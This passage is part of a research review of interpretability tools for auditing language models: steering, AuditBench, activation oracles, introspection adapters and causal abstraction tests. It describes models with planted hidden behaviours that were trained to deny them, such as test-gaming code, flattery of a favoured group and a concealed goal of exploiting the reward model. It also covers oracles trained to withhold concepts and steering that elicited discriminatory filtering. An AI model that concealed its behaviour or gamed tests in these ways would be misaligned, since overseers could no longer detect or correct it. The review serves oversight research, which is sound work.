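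The steering vector is the average difference between the two classes, (0.5, 0.5, 0, −0.5). Adding it to one of the class B inputs, (0, 0, 1, 0), gives (0.5, 0.5, 1, −0.5). The silent unit's sum is now 0.5 + 0.5 − 1 + 0.5 = 0.5, so the unit fires and flips the decision to A. The steering appears to have worked, but it acted only through a pathway that the network never normally uses.

Cyberey and colleagues reduce this risk by tying the strength of steering to the range of gender signal the model normally shows. Some risk remains, because a normal amount of gender signal could still be abnormal in combination with the rest of a loan application. Grant and colleagues give a geometric example. If normal activations fill a circle of radius 1, then (1, 0) and (0, 1) are both normal. Combining the first coordinate of (1, 0) with the second coordinate of (0, 1) gives (1, 1), which lies outside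 the circle.

In *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, Liu and Chen (2026) investigated how often this misleads researchers, using four language models with up to seven billion parameters and simple tasks such as choosing between "he" and "she". In unmodified models, at most 0.8% of successful standard interventions depended on units being outside their normal range. To check the test behind this figure, Liu and Chen planted hidden pathways in the models. The test caught 80–94% of the misleading successes when individual units left their normal range, but at most 2.6% when only the combination of units was abnormal. This is reassuring about the kind of pathway in the tiny network above, but not about unusual combinations, which are the more likely problem in the credit audit. Measuring how far the steered activations were from normal ones didn't help much, because interventions that worked through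 a planted pathway were often closer to normal than genuine ones.

Another warning sign is an unexpectedly large effect. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking For?* (2023) describes an early example of a patch that worked through a dormant pathway. *Whose Effect Is It?* (2026) points out that this misleading patch changed a single direction but had a much larger effect than replacing all the activations at the same place. A direction that the 2023 researchers considered genuine also had a larger effect than full replacement, so the comparison can raise suspicion but can't prove that a patch is misleading.

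The credit results show the same pattern. Replacing all of a layer's activations with those from the "female" version of an application would give the same rating as submitting that version. For Llama-3.1-8B, this switch from "male" to "female" changes the rating by 0.7 points, while steering along one direction changes it by 5.1. Steering might have activated an unused pathway, or it might have supplied a much stronger gender signal than one word in a long form. The results with first names favour the second explanation because, without any intervention, names have a larger effect than the gender field.

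One way to avoid the problem is to change the input and measure the activations. In *Who Do Language Models Think Is Competent?*, Fuentes and Mueller (2026) changed only the demographic details in a prompt and measured the model's internal estimate of the user's expertise. These estimates varied more between groups than the reading level of the models' answers. The activations came from ordinary prompts, so they were not out of range. Fuentes and Mueller still needed steering to show that the estimate affects decisions, and that part of their evidence is open to the same objection. In a hiring task, steering Gemma-2-2B towards "expert" raised the share of candidates it would hire from 49.6% to 74.6%, and steering it the other way lowered the share to 24.8%.

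### What the auditor had to supply

The auditor needs white-box access to the model, a concept to test, and examples that contrast the concept's two ends. The examples do not need labels, because the auditor can sort them using the model's own answers, but the model has to recognize the concept. The auditor also has to decide that the concept should not affect the outcome and write realistic test cases.

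For the credit, court and admissions tasks, the audit compares the model's decisions under different gender or race signals. An auditor can therefore measure how much the decisions depend on these signals without knowing the correct decision in any individual case, or which applicants will repay their loans. The medical task does require correct answers, because the researchers measured how steering affects accuracy in that task.

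Researchers with full access to small open models ran this audit, and no weak model took part. ChatGPT wrote the example sentences and was probably more capable than the models under test. An overseer could be worse than the model at judging credit risk and still run the audit, although Cyberey and colleagues did not test this. It would have to recognize when a steering result is misleading. The method also assumes that the model represents a concept along a single direction, which is not true of every concept.

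## An AI investigator searching for planted behaviours

The auditors in the credit study picked gender and race in advance and measured how much each one mattered. Often an overseer has no such lead and must first work out what kind of fault a model might have. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) tested how well an AI agent can do this. The agent examines a model with a planted behaviour, using ordinary conversation and usually one extra tool, and then guesses what the behaviour is.

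The investigator runs on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from Anthropic, and its targets are versions of Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from Meta. Haiku 4.5 is newer and generally more capable than Llama 3.3 70B, so the results show what a fairly capable investigator can do. Any conclusion about an investigator weaker than its targets is an inference.

### The targets and the test

The benchmark has 56 models and 14 planted behaviours. Some behaviours are easy to notice, such as flattering the user in nearly every reply. Others appear only in particular situations. One model gives nothing but positive feedback to people who work at Anthropic and treats everyone else normally. Another slightly favours Russia's interests in policy discussions. A third, given a programming problem with no solution, writes code that simply returns the answers the tests expect.

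Each behaviour comes in four versions, which combine two ways of teaching the behaviour with two ways of training the model not to admit to it. The researchers trained half of the models on example conversations that show the behaviour, and the other half on invented documents that describe it. In the second stage, they trained half of the models not to admit to the behaviour by plain fine-tuning on replies that reveal nothing, and the rest with KTO, which also penalizes replies that reveal it. This second stage made a large difference. Sheshadri and colleagues report in a post about the benchmark that without it, document-trained models confessed on about 51% of test prompts and conversation-trained models on about 9%.

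By default, the investigator can only chat with the target and give it instructions. After writing 25,000 tokens, it lists ten guesses, and another language model judges whether any of them matches the planted behaviour. The researchers ran the investigator 16 times on each target with each tool, which makes 896 runs per tool.

The scoring is generous because a list of ten common AI faults would sometimes include the right one without any evidence. However, an investigator gets no credit for finding a real fault that nobody planted. The investigator also knows that every target has a planted behaviour, so the benchmark measures how well the investigator can identify a fault, not whether it can tell a faulty model from a sound one.

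### Tools that change the target and tools that only read it

Steering is the only white-box tool that changes the target's activations. The investigator sends a message and receives two replies, one normal and one produced with a vector added to the target's activations at layer 40 of 80. The researchers built one vector from the difference between an honest and a deceptive reply, hoping it would make the target more honest about its behaviour. They built another by comparing openings that tend to draw out a confession with bland ones, such as an offer to help.

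The other white-box tools read the target's activations and leave them unchanged:

- A *sparse autoencoder* is a separate network that breaks activations down into many possible features, only a few of which are active at once. Each feature has a short description, so the investigator receives a list of topics that seem to be active inside the target.
- The *logit lens* shows what the target would predict if it stopped computing early. A language model normally turns only its last layer's activations into a prediction of the next word, and the logit lens applies the same step to an earlier layer.
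- An *activation oracle* is a language model that answers questions about another model's activations.

Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, trained their oracles on about a million examples. A typical prompt gives a layer number, a few placeholder symbols and a question, such as whether the text the target was reading is positive. The oracle receives the target's activations at the placeholders:

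*h*′ = *h* + |*h*| × *v* / |*v*|

Here *h* is the oracle's own activation at a placeholder, *v* is the activation from the target, and the bars stand for length. The formula rescales *v* to the length of *h* before adding it, so that activations from different layers are added at a similar strength. This changes the oracle's activations but not the target's.

Each oracle is a fine-tuned copy of the model that the target came from, so it is about as capable as the target. The oracles can find information that the target never puts into words. In one test, the targets hinted at a secret word without ever using it. The oracle named the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier method that reads internals. But it often guessed wrong, and it had no training in expressing uncertainty.

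In AuditBench, the investigator, Haiku 4.5, had little control over the white-box tools. For the three that read activations, the researchers ran each target on 50 general prompts and gave the investigator the results, so it could not ask the oracle its own questions. With steering, it could write the prompts, but it never had to design the intervention on the target's activations because the researchers had already chosen the vector, layer and strength. They chose the strength using 12 of the 56 models, whose planted behaviours they knew.

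The black-box tools mostly take the target out of its usual role as an assistant. With *prefilling*, the investigator writes the first words of the target's reply and the target continues from there, much as the strong model continued from a hint in Woodpecker Distillation. With *user sampling*, the target writes the user's next message instead of its own reply. With *text completion*, it continues raw text outside any conversation. The target may reveal more in these formats than it would as an assistant.

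Each of these three tools also has a "scaffolded" version, in which a second copy of Haiku 4.5 writes 20 or 100 varied prompts, a program runs them all on the target, and the investigator reads the results. The last black-box tool provides summaries of conversations that Petri, a separate auditing agent, has already had with the target.

### How often the investigator succeeded

The table shows the overall success rates that Sheshadri and colleagues report in the latest version of the paper.

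| Tool, in addition to ordinary chat | Access | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | Black-box | 35.5% |
| Scaffolded text completion | Black-box | 58.0% |
| Scaffolded user sampling | Black-box | 53.2% |
| Scaffolded prefilling | Black-box | 51.6% |
| The same three tools without scaffolding | Black-box | 34.5–35.0% |
| Petri summaries | Black-box | 30.9% |
| Honesty steering | White-box | 22.3% |

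Sending the target many varied prompts helped the investigator more than access to the target's internals did. The three tools that did this were the best, but they added nothing without the scaffolding. Honesty steering made the investigator perform much worse than it did with no extra tool.

These averages combine very different results for different training methods. Averaged over all tools, the investigator succeeded in 51.3% of runs on document-trained models that were trained not to confess with plain fine-tuning, but in only 22.2% on conversation-trained models that were trained not to confess with KTO. In the second group, the investigator did worse with nine of the twelve tools than with no tool, and the best tool raised its success rate by only 2.1 percentage points.

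Scaffolded text completion reached 86.6% and 82.6% on the two document-trained groups. Its overall average was 58.0%, so it must have averaged only about 31% on the conversation-trained groups. This makes sense because a model that learned its behaviour from documents is likely to reveal it when it writes documents.

The white-box tools also did best on the easiest group, where they raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. Activation oracles and the confession vector were the strongest, and each beat the default on 8 of the 14 behaviours. On conversation-trained models with plain fine-tuning, the white-box average was within one percentage point of the default. On the two KTO groups, it was 3.5 and 3.8 points lower than the default.

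Nobody knows which of these groups a future model with a hidden fault would most resemble. All of them may be too easy as tests, because narrow fine-tuning tends to leave clear traces in a model's activations, whereas a fault that emerged gradually throughout training might not.

### When a tool made the difference

One planted behaviour is scepticism about AI regulation, which appears only when the conversation turns to specific laws. On the document-trained version with plain fine-tuning, the investigator found this behaviour in 1 of 16 runs with ordinary chat and in 8 of 16 with sparse autoencoders. The autoencoder's list included features for AI governance, regulation and criticism of government, so the investigator asked about AI policy until it noticed that the target was unusually critical of regulation in that one field.

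If the tool had made no difference, a gap this large would still occur about 1.5% of the time. The researchers picked this example from 672 combinations of tool and target, so a few such gaps would be unsurprising. The better evidence that the tool helped is that the features were about the right topic and the investigator followed them up. Other tools did better than sparse autoencoders on this target. Activation oracles led to the right answer in 14 of 16 runs, and scaffolded prefilling and text completion did so in 15 each.

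No white-box tool helped the investigator with the model that gives only positive feedback to Anthropic researchers. User sampling helped because the target invented users who mentioned working at Anthropic. The investigator then tried users from different AI companies and found that the target favoured those from Anthropic. On models trained with plain fine-tuning, the scaffolded version of this tool led to success in 15 of 16 runs when the training data was documents and 14 of 16 when it was conversations.

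In both examples, the investigator used the tool only to decide where to look. It confirmed the behaviour by chatting with the target, which required no access to the target's internals.

### The tool-to-agent gap

Sheshadri and colleagues also assessed the tools without an investigator. In one test, they showed Claude Sonnet 4.5 a tool's output and the planted behaviour, and asked whether the output was strong evidence for that behaviour. Tools that did well on such tests often failed to help the investigator, a mismatch the researchers call the *tool-to-agent gap*. Some gap is expected, because Sonnet only had to recognize evidence for a behaviour it had been told about, while the investigator had to work out what the behaviour was. The researchers identify three causes.

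Investigators underused good tools. In two thirds of the runs that offered plain text completion, they never tried it. Scaffolded text completion reliably brought out some behaviours in document-trained models, but investigators given the plain version succeeded on those behaviours in only about 15% of runs. With prefilling, investigators often chose opening words that the target would probably have used anyway, which defeats the purpose. Scaffolding helped because it sent varied prompts automatically.

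Misleading output also drew investigators away from better questions. Steering towards honesty often made targets confess to faults they did not have, and investigators spent their time on these false leads. Petri's standard scenarios focus on sabotage and other high-stakes situations, which few of the planted behaviours involve. Investigators who read its summaries questioned the target only about a third as often as those without them. In half of these runs, they used their questions to test ideas from Petri, such as whether the target was trying to preserve itself. They found the model that withholds information to protect animals in 37 of 64 runs, compared with 60 of 64 without the summaries. But the summaries helped investigators find the model that agrees with users even when the users are wrong, in 41 of 64 runs instead of 17.

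Finally, investigators often had good evidence but did not think of the right explanation. For the model that writes code to match the tests, the sparse autoencoder listed a feature for the input and output formats of competitive programming problems. That is close to the planted behaviour, but the investigators asked general questions about puzzles and code. Another target becomes more excitable as a conversation goes on. Petri's summaries described this directly, but investigators mistook it for sycophancy, the habit of telling users what they want to hear.

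### Better steering and better oracles

*Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (Herbster, Zborowski and colleagues, 2026) showed that honesty steering can work much better than it did in AuditBench. The steering vector comes from 50 scenarios in which a model has made a specific mistake, such as missing a security flaw in code, and the affected user asks about it. The researchers collected an honest and a dishonest reply from the model for each scenario, then fitted a classifier to separate the activations for honest replies from those for dishonest ones.

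They also changed how the vector is applied. AuditBench added the same vector at every word position, including those where the activations already looked honest. One of the new methods intervenes only where the honesty signal is too low:

*a*′ = *a* + (*s* − *ρ*)*v̂*, if *ρ* < *m*

*a*′ = *a*, otherwise

As in the gender audit, *v̂* is the steering direction with length 1 and *ρ* is the amount of signal already in the activations *a*. The threshold *m* separates honest from dishonest replies, and *s* is a level on the honest side. If *m* is 0 and *s* is 5, the method sets the signal to 5 at a position where it was −3 and makes no change at a position where it was 2. A second method reflects signals below the threshold to the other side, so −3 becomes 3, or more if the researchers increase the strength.

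Herbster and colleagues gave these methods to an AuditBench investigator and report success rates of about 83% to 91%. The result covers only the two document-trained groups, and its baselines differ from those in the latest version of AuditBench:

| Tool | Herbster and colleagues, both document-trained groups | Latest AuditBench, document-trained groups |
|---|---|---|
| None | 42–44% | 40.2% (plain fine-tuning) |
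| Original honesty steering | 35–39% | About 29% (plain fine-tuning) |
| New honesty steering | 83–91% | – |
| Scaffolded text completion | – | 86.6% (plain fine-tuning), 82.6% (KTO) |

Sheshadri and colleagues retrained their KTO models after the first version, which may explain part of the mismatch. They had found that some of these models invented a user's reply after finishing their own, and traced this to mistakes in the training data. They corrected the data and repeated all their experiments.

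The new steering is a large improvement on the old against either set of baselines. It roughly matches the best black-box tool on the same kinds of model, so the result does not show that an investigator needs access to internals. It is still unclear whether the new steering would help with the conversation-trained models, on which almost everything else failed. A success rate also doesn't count false confessions, which were the main problem with the original tool.

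The improvement came with lower accuracy on the MMLU exam questions, which matters for interpreting the steered replies. The method in the formula lowered Llama's score from 82.2% to 65.8%, because many neutral texts fell below the honesty threshold. The reflecting method lowered it only to 78.9%.

Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues (2026), in *Building Better Activation Oracles*, tried to make the oracles less vague and less likely to make things up. The largest gain, about a third of the total, came from better training questions. A language model split another model's written reasoning in two and asked about the second part, and the oracle had to answer from the activations of the first. The researchers also fed the oracle activations from five neighbouring layers instead of one. On their own set of tests, the score, adjusted for chance, rose from 0.244 to 0.435, although they describe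 the gains in capability as marginal and consider the more specific and reliable answers the main benefit. They ran these tests on Qwen3-8B and did not use AuditBench, so the results don't show whether the improved oracles would help an investigator find more planted behaviours.

In a secret-word test, the oracle was right 46.6% of the time. When Bauer and colleagues asked it ten times and kept an answer only if at least eight of the ten agreed, the answers they kept were right 94.3% of the time, but they got an answer for only 19.4% of the items. An investigator could use this filter to reduce misleading output without knowing which answers are plausible.

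### Making the target report its own behaviour

In *Introspection Adapters*, Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026) changed the target's weights instead of its activations. They planted known behaviours in hundreds of copies of Llama 3.3 70B and trained one adapter, a small set of additional weights, that makes each copy describe its own behaviour when asked. They then attached the adapter to models that were not used to train it. Investigators with this tool found the planted behaviour in 59% of AuditBench runs, compared with 53% for the next-best tool and 44% for the best white-box tool. These comparison figures appear to come from the first version of the benchmark. In the latest version, scaffolded text completion reaches 58.0%, so the adapter's lead may have almost disappeared.

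The adapter worked better on larger models. In a series of Qwen models, it described planted behaviours correctly 37.7% of the time with 0.6 billion parameters and 77.3% with 14 billion. This is promising for a weaker overseer because the target handles the difficult task of putting the behaviour into words, although the overseer still has to judge whether the description is accurate.

The descriptions can also leave out the most important part. One model had been trained to have a hidden goal, exploiting flaws in the system that scores its replies, and dozens of habits that served this goal. The model reported 16 of 52 habits with the adapter, up from 2 without it, but never mentioned the goal. The adapter was also less sensitive to behaviours that the model already had before the adapter's training began. With the adapter, the model reported two such behaviours 8% and 10% of the time, compared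 with 22% and 26% when the researchers planted the same behaviours afterwards. The lower figures are the relevant ones for a developer checking an original model rather than a fine-tuned copy.

### What a weaker investigator could do

AuditBench uses only one investigator model, so it does not show how success depends on the investigator's ability, though the causes of the tool-to-agent gap give some idea. The easiest cause to fix is the investigator failing to use a good tool, because a program can call the tool automatically. A weak model might write less varied prompts than Haiku 4.5 did, but only a few of the hundred prompts need to bring out the behaviour.

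False leads are harder to deal with. A weaker investigator would probably be worse at recognizing them, although it would help to ask an oracle repeatedly and to test every suspicion in ordinary conversation. Testing in conversation works only if the investigator can recognize the fault. Almost anyone can spot flattery, but code that passes its tests by returning the expected answers is harder to spot. The investigator may also miss a subtle flaw in work that it could not have done itself.

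The main obstacle is likely to be coming up with the right explanation. Haiku 4.5 often failed to do this even when it had relevant evidence and the target was no stronger than itself. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of research on model internals, describes agents that would do more than the one in AuditBench. For example, such an agent could train a probe for gender, turn the probe into a steering vector, and test whether the target uses that direction. According to the survey, a model would probably struggle to hide deception from such an agent if the agent were capable enough, but a weaker overseer may not be.

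The overseer might have a copy of the strong model read its activations, as with activation oracles. *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (2025) gives some reason to prefer a similar model. It compared several models at explaining the activations of Llama-3.1-8B and found that those with more similar activations generally gave better explanations. But a less similar model can also work. *Universal Activation Verbalizer* (2026) uses one shared model to explain the activations of others, including models of different families and sizes, by training a small translator for each.

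The overseer has to trust an activation reader whose answers it may be unable to check. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) describes fine-tuned oracles that do not report particular concepts even though the information is in the activations. An overseer relying on such an oracle could take the missing report as a sign that nothing was wrong.

### Steering a large model with a small model's vector

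No published experiment appears to have had a clearly weaker model choose interventions on a stronger model's activations and interpret the results. AuditBench would be a convenient place to try this, because its models, tools and investigator are public and a researcher could replace Haiku 4.5 with a weaker model.

The closest existing work transfers steering vectors from small models to larger ones. Huang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Cross-model Transferability among Large Language Models on the Platonic Representations of Concepts*, used vectors from a Qwen model with half a billion parameters to change the replies of one with seven billion. *Linear Representation Transferability Hypothesis* (2025) used vectors from a Gemma model with two billion parameters to steer one with nine billion.

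Bonás, Almeida and colleagues (2026), in *PRISM*, tried this on a safety problem, and with larger models. They looked for a direction associated with harmful tool use, such as filtering job applicants by neighbourhood. The two models' activations have different coordinates, so the researchers ran both on the same harmless prompts and fitted a translation:

large model's activations ≈ *W* × small model's activations + *b*

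Multiplying the small model's direction by *W* gives the corresponding direction in the large model. The constant *b* drops out because a direction has no starting point. In one example, Ministral-3-14B refused to exclude applicants who had gone to public schools or lived in poor areas. After the researchers added a direction from the eight-billion-parameter model in the same family, it proposed the discriminatory filter. Subtracting such a direction is meant to have the opposite effect. Bonás and colleagues report successful transfers to models with up to 70 billion parameters. The direction for the largest model came from an eight-billion-parameter version of Llama.

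So a small model's internal representation can help intervene on a larger one. But the small model supplied only the direction. The researchers decided which behaviour to look for and judged the results. They also needed white-box access to the large model to fit the translation and to choose the intervention's layer and strength.

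## Testing a causal hypothesis about how a model computes its answer

Learning how a model goes wrong, and not only what it does wrong, requires testing a causal hypothesis about its intermediate steps. *Interpretability at Scale* (Wu, Geiger and colleagues, 2023) tested such hypotheses on Alpaca, an early instruction-following model with seven billion parameters. Alpaca is now outdated, but recent work such as *Programmable Semantic Interventions* (2026) still scores hypotheses in a similar way. The study had no weak supervisor, because the overseers were specialists with full access to a small open model.

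### Four ways to check a price

Alpaca received a price range and an amount, and had to say "yes" if the amount was inside the range and "no" otherwise. It was right 85% of the time. The researchers wrote down four algorithms that would always give the right answer:

- *Left boundary*: check whether the amount is above the lower limit, store the result, and bring in the upper limit only at the last step.
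- *Left and right boundary*: store the results of both checks, and say "yes" if both are true.
- *Midpoint distance*: store the midpoint of the range, and say "yes" if the amount is no further from it than half the width of the range.
- *Bracket identity*: store the range as a single unit, and compare the amount with it at the end.

Researchers can't distinguish these algorithms by their ordinary answers, which are identical. But each algorithm stores a different intermediate result, so changing the stored result should affect each algorithm's answer differently.

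### Swapping one intermediate result

An *interchange intervention* is activation patching with a prediction made in advance. It uses two problems, a base and a source. Suppose the base asks whether $2.00 is between $4.00 and $9.00, and the source asks whether $8.00 is between $3.00 and $7.00. The correct answer to both is "no".

To test the left-boundary hypothesis, the researcher first makes the swap in the algorithm. In the source problem, "above the lower limit" is true. Putting that result into the base problem changes the algorithm's answer to "yes", because $2.00 is still below the base's upper limit of $9.00. The researcher then makes the same swap in Alpaca: they run the base problem and replace the activations that are hypothesized to carry the check's result with those from the source. If Alpaca now outputs "yes", its answer matches the algorithm's.

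Copying the source's answer would not produce this "yes", and two of the rival algorithms would give "no" when their own variables are swapped. Under bracket identity, the base would get the source's range, and $2.00 is not between $3.00 and $7.00. Under midpoint distance, the base would get the source's midpoint of $5.00, which is $3.00 from the amount and so further than $2.50, half the width of the base's range.

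*Interchange intervention accuracy*, or IIA, is the share of swaps after which the model and the algorithm agree:

IIA = swaps with the same answer from model and algorithm / all swaps

The difficult part is finding the activations to swap. Alpaca has 4,096 of them at each layer and word position, and a single check may be spread over many. Suppose two activations are 3 and 1 in the base and 5 and 5 in the source, and that their sum represents the check while their difference represents something else. Swapping either activation alone would change both the sum and the difference. The researcher can instead replace the base's sum of 4 with the source's 10 and keep the base's difference of 2, which gives activations of 6 and 4.

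Wu and colleagues did this for all 4,096 activations with a rotation *R*, which expresses them in new coordinates:

*a*′ = *R*⁻¹(source values for the swapped coordinates, base values for the rest)

They trained *R* so that as many swaps as possible gave the predicted answer, running a separate search for each hypothesis, layer and position. Training also determined how many coordinates to swap. In successful runs, each variable took up only 5–10% of the coordinates.

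| Hypothesis | Highest IIA | Approximate IIA with a random rotation |
|---|---|---|
| Left boundary | 0.90 | 0.50 |
| Left and right boundary | 0.86 | 0.50 |
| Midpoint distance | 0.70 | 0.60 |
| Bracket identity | 0.72 | 0.60 |

Since Alpaca was right only 85% of the time, the two boundary hypotheses did about as well as anyone could expect. The test doesn't show which is better, but both can be true, because one is a less detailed version of the other. The activations that carried the checks appeared around layer 10, a word or two after the amount.

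A trained search can also find accidental patterns, so Wu and colleagues checked whether their results held in new settings. A rotation trained on the range $5.49 to $8.49 worked about as well on $2.51 to $5.51 (IIA of 0.94 and 0.95, respectively). The boundary hypothesis also held when irrelevant text came before the instruction and when the answers were changed to "True" and "False", with an IIA of 0.83 in both cases.

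The same search on a model with the same design but random weights, which could not do the task, reached an IIA of up to 0.69. That is little better than the 0.66 from always giving the most common answer, and the IIA fell to zero in the new settings. A score of about 0.7, like those of the two poor hypotheses, is therefore weak evidence that a model uses the hypothesized algorithm.

### Inputs the model gets wrong

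The most relevant test for an overseer looking for faults used 1,000 examples that Alpaca got wrong. The left-and-right-boundary hypothesis had an IIA of 0.71 on these, compared with 0.88 on examples Alpaca got right. The pattern of scores across layers and positions was similar to the original one, with a correlation of 0.84. The researchers suggest that Alpaca processes these inputs the same way as the others and may only narrowly miss the right answer.

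The similar map is evidence that Alpaca does not switch to an entirely different procedure on these inputs, but it doesn't show where the mistake occurs. The same map could result if Alpaca gets one of the checks wrong when the amount is close to a limit, or if it gets both checks right and combines them wrongly in later layers.

The score of 0.71 is also less impressive than it looks. Wu and colleagues compare it with Alpaca's accuracy on these examples, which is zero by design, but swaps with no effect can still score above zero because the task has only two possible answers. Suppose the right answer is "yes" and Alpaca answers "no". If a swap should change the answer to "no", Alpaca's answer will match the algorithm's even if the swap does nothing. Swaps with no effect would therefore get a score equal to the share of swaps that should change the answer. The random-rotation scores suggest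 this share is around half, which would make 0.71 a modest result.

None of the four algorithms could explain a wrong answer, because all four always give the right one. An algorithm that explained Alpaca's errors would have to produce the same wrong answers, for instance by comparing only the whole dollars and ignoring the cents. Wu and colleagues leave the modelling of errors to future work. *Bucketing the Good Apples* (2026) takes a step in this direction by replacing the single average score with a search for the inputs on which a hypothesis holds and those on which it fails. An overseer would then at least know which inputs need another explanation.

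### Matching any algorithm to any network

A rotation is one kind of *alignment map*, a function that expresses activations in coordinates that correspond to an algorithm's variables. Rotations are linear, but the theory behind these tests, called causal abstraction, allows other maps too. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove that without limits on the map, every algorithm for a task perfectly matches every network that solves it. Their proof makes five assumptions:

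- The possible inputs are countable, as all finite texts are.
- Different inputs always produce different activations, so no layer loses information about the input.
- At every layer, some setting of the activations produces each possible output.
- The network has enough parts, in a suitable order, to pair with the algorithm's steps.
- The network solves the task.

They consider these reasonable in practice, although the second and third can fail in some settings. The result holds because a complicated enough map can itself perform the computation that the researcher attributes to the network. If the activations still contain the whole input, the map can recover that input, compute the algorithm's answer, and produce activations that make the network give that answer.

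Philosophers faced a similar problem when they asked when a physical system, such as a brain, counts as carrying out a computation. If any mapping between the system and the computation is allowed, far too many systems qualify. Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025) connect the two debates in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* and argue that the choice of mappings is best studied together with generalization and prediction. Geiger also worked on the Alpaca study.

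The proof shows only that such maps exist, so Sutter and colleagues tried to train some. They dropped the assumption that the network solves the task and used networks with random weights. On a yes-or-no task about whether pairs of inputs were equal, non-linear maps reached an IIA of over 80% in a small untrained network. They then tested Pythia language models with 31 to 410 million parameters on sentences such as "Anna and Ben were at the bar. Ben gave the mango to", where the right continuation is "Anna". The maps matched an algorithm for this task almost perfectly to untrained models of every size. These matches can't describe how the untrained models find the right name, because those models have no method for finding it.

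The trained maps did not always work. One algorithm for the equality task stayed at around 50%, probably because the maps were too small for it. On the name task, the maps failed on test sentences with names that had not appeared in training. Testing on new kinds of input therefore catches some false matches, though the maps did work on ordinary test examples.

One response is to allow only linear maps, as Wu and colleagues did. On the largest Pythia model, the IIA of a linear map rose roughly in step with the model's ability during training, whereas that of a complicated map was almost perfect from the start. But a linear map will miss a variable that the model stores in a non-linear way, so a low score could mean either that the hypothesis is wrong or that the map is too simple. Sutter and colleagues call this the *non-linear representation dilemma*. They advise using linear maps when there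 is reason to think the model stores the variable linearly, and see no principled way to choose a map otherwise.

### False matches with linear maps

Linear maps can also mislead. Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Parasite Features*, invented a grammar rule in which "the man next to the counter" takes "is" and "the woman next to the counter" takes "are". No competent model of English follows this rule, but a linear map made Pythia-1B appear to follow it, even on new test sentences.

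A simplified version with two activations shows how. The first, *g*, is −1 for "man" and 1 for "woman", and the model ignores it when choosing the verb. The second, *n*, makes the verb singular at −1 and plural at 1. It is −1 in both sentences, since both subjects are singular. Suppose the map treats the sum *g* + *n* as the variable to swap and leaves *g* alone. The sum is −2 for the man and 0 for the woman. Putting the woman's 0 into the man's sentence while *g* stays at −1 raises *n* to 1, so the model writes "are". The swap changes the verb because the sum combines *g*, which the model ignores here, with *n*, which it uses.

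The silent unit in Grant and colleagues' tiny network played no part in normal decisions, but here the model regularly uses the direction that controls the verb, so checking for abnormal activations may not reveal the trick. The map was a rotation followed by an adjustment to two coordinates, only slightly more flexible than the maps in the Alpaca study. Rotations alone worked less well, but the researchers prove that rotations alone can fail in the same way under stricter conditions.

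The grammar rule was implausible, but the same thing happened with a plausible hypothesis about addition. When Llama-3.1-8B adds 27 and 64, it might store the fact that 7 + 4 carries a one. If so, replacing this with the "no carry" from 18 + 11 should change the answer from 91 to 81. With a suitable map, such swaps often worked, and an overseer who saw only the successful swaps would have believed the hypothesis. But removing the two dimensions that the map had found only lowered Llama's accuracy at addition from 99.1% to 98.8%, so it apparently did not need them. This is strong evidence but not proof, because models can sometimes compensate for a missing part.

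### A search that restored a skill without finding the cause

*When Skills Fail to Compose* (2026) investigated the cause of a failure in small open models of up to seven billion parameters. The overseers were again researchers with full access. They taught each model separate skills as *soft prompts*, which are blocks of learned vectors placed before the input while the model's weights stay fixed. One skill shifts the digits of a number to the left, so 26647378 becomes 66473782. Another swaps neighbouring digits, which would turn that result into 66747328.

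Almost every skill worked when used alone. When the researchers put two blocks in front of the same number, average accuracy on the digit tasks was between 0.9% and 6.4%, depending on the model. When they ran the skills one after the other in separate calls, average accuracy was between 88.2% and 100%.

To look for the cause, the researchers took cases in which the first skill's effect had disappeared and replaced the activations at one layer with activations from a run where that skill still worked. They chose the best source, layer and position separately for each case. On the three smaller models, this raised the accuracy of the full answers by at least 10 percentage points in 19 of 30 cases. In 18 of those 19, it also worked clearly better than using activations from a run with the wrong skill. The replacement failed in both cases on the largest model.

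If the failures had one local cause, a replacement at the same location should work across cases. A later analysis therefore fixed one source, layer and position for each model. It measured how strongly the model favoured the right first digit, without generating new answers. By this measure, the replacement beat every control in 7 of 39 cases. This count is not directly comparable with the earlier 19 successes, because the two use different measures and different sets of cases.

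Some of the 19 successful interventions may not have repaired anything. In 12 of them, the replacement activations came from a run whose answer already determined the correct answer. For example, the source run might produce the correct digits with each one inverted, so the model would only have to do a simple conversion.

Other interventions also failed to identify a cause:

- Averaging out activations that seemed to carry the first skill's result did not affect that skill in any of 32 cases.
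- Stopping the model from reading the second block in the early layers met the criteria for success in none of 22 cases.
- Replacing small groups of attention heads, the components that move information between word positions, did not restore the combined skill.
- Wider searches on the largest model succeeded in 1 of 8 cases for single locations and 1 of 5 for bands of several layers.

When the researchers stopped the model from reading the second block at every layer, the first skill was still missing in all 22 cases. This does not rule out the second block as a cause, because the intervention introduced another possible cause. It left an empty gap between the first skill and the number, and the researchers had already found that a gap of 20 positions suppresses almost every skill by itself (63 of 66).

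A successful replacement shows that the later layers can use a working state. The original failure might still have a different cause, such as many small interactions across the network or a fault somewhere nobody tested. Similarly, a weak model's hint can lead to a right answer without identifying the mistake.

### Who comes up with the hypothesis

In all these studies, people supplied the hypotheses. *Can Neural Networks Learn by Experimenting on Themselves?* (2026) describes this as a general feature of causal abstraction, in which the researcher proposes a structure and then tests it. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that they could test only the algorithms they thought of.

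This is a serious problem for a weaker overseer, which needs the algorithm to determine what the model should say after each swap. Writing an algorithm for a price check is easy, but an overseer that can't solve a competition maths problem can't write an algorithm that solves it either. It could still test more limited predictions, such as that swapping a value between two problems should not change the answers if the value is the same in both. If the stronger model uses a method that the overseer has never seen, the overseer's hypotheses may not include the right one.

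An AI agent could propose the hypotheses instead. Haklay, Prakash and colleagues (2026), in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents*, built one on Claude Opus 4.1 and had it explain components of much weaker models, from GPT-2 Small to LLaMA-7B. The researchers first told the agent which components mattered for the task. For each component, it proposed three to five hypotheses, chose experiments such as activation patching, and revised the hypotheses, using an average of about 14 tool calls.

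The agent's explanations often agreed with the ones human experts had published for the same six tasks. But a simpler system, in which Claude received a fixed set of results and answered in one go, did about as well. The agent therefore gained no consistent advantage on this measure from designing its own experiments.

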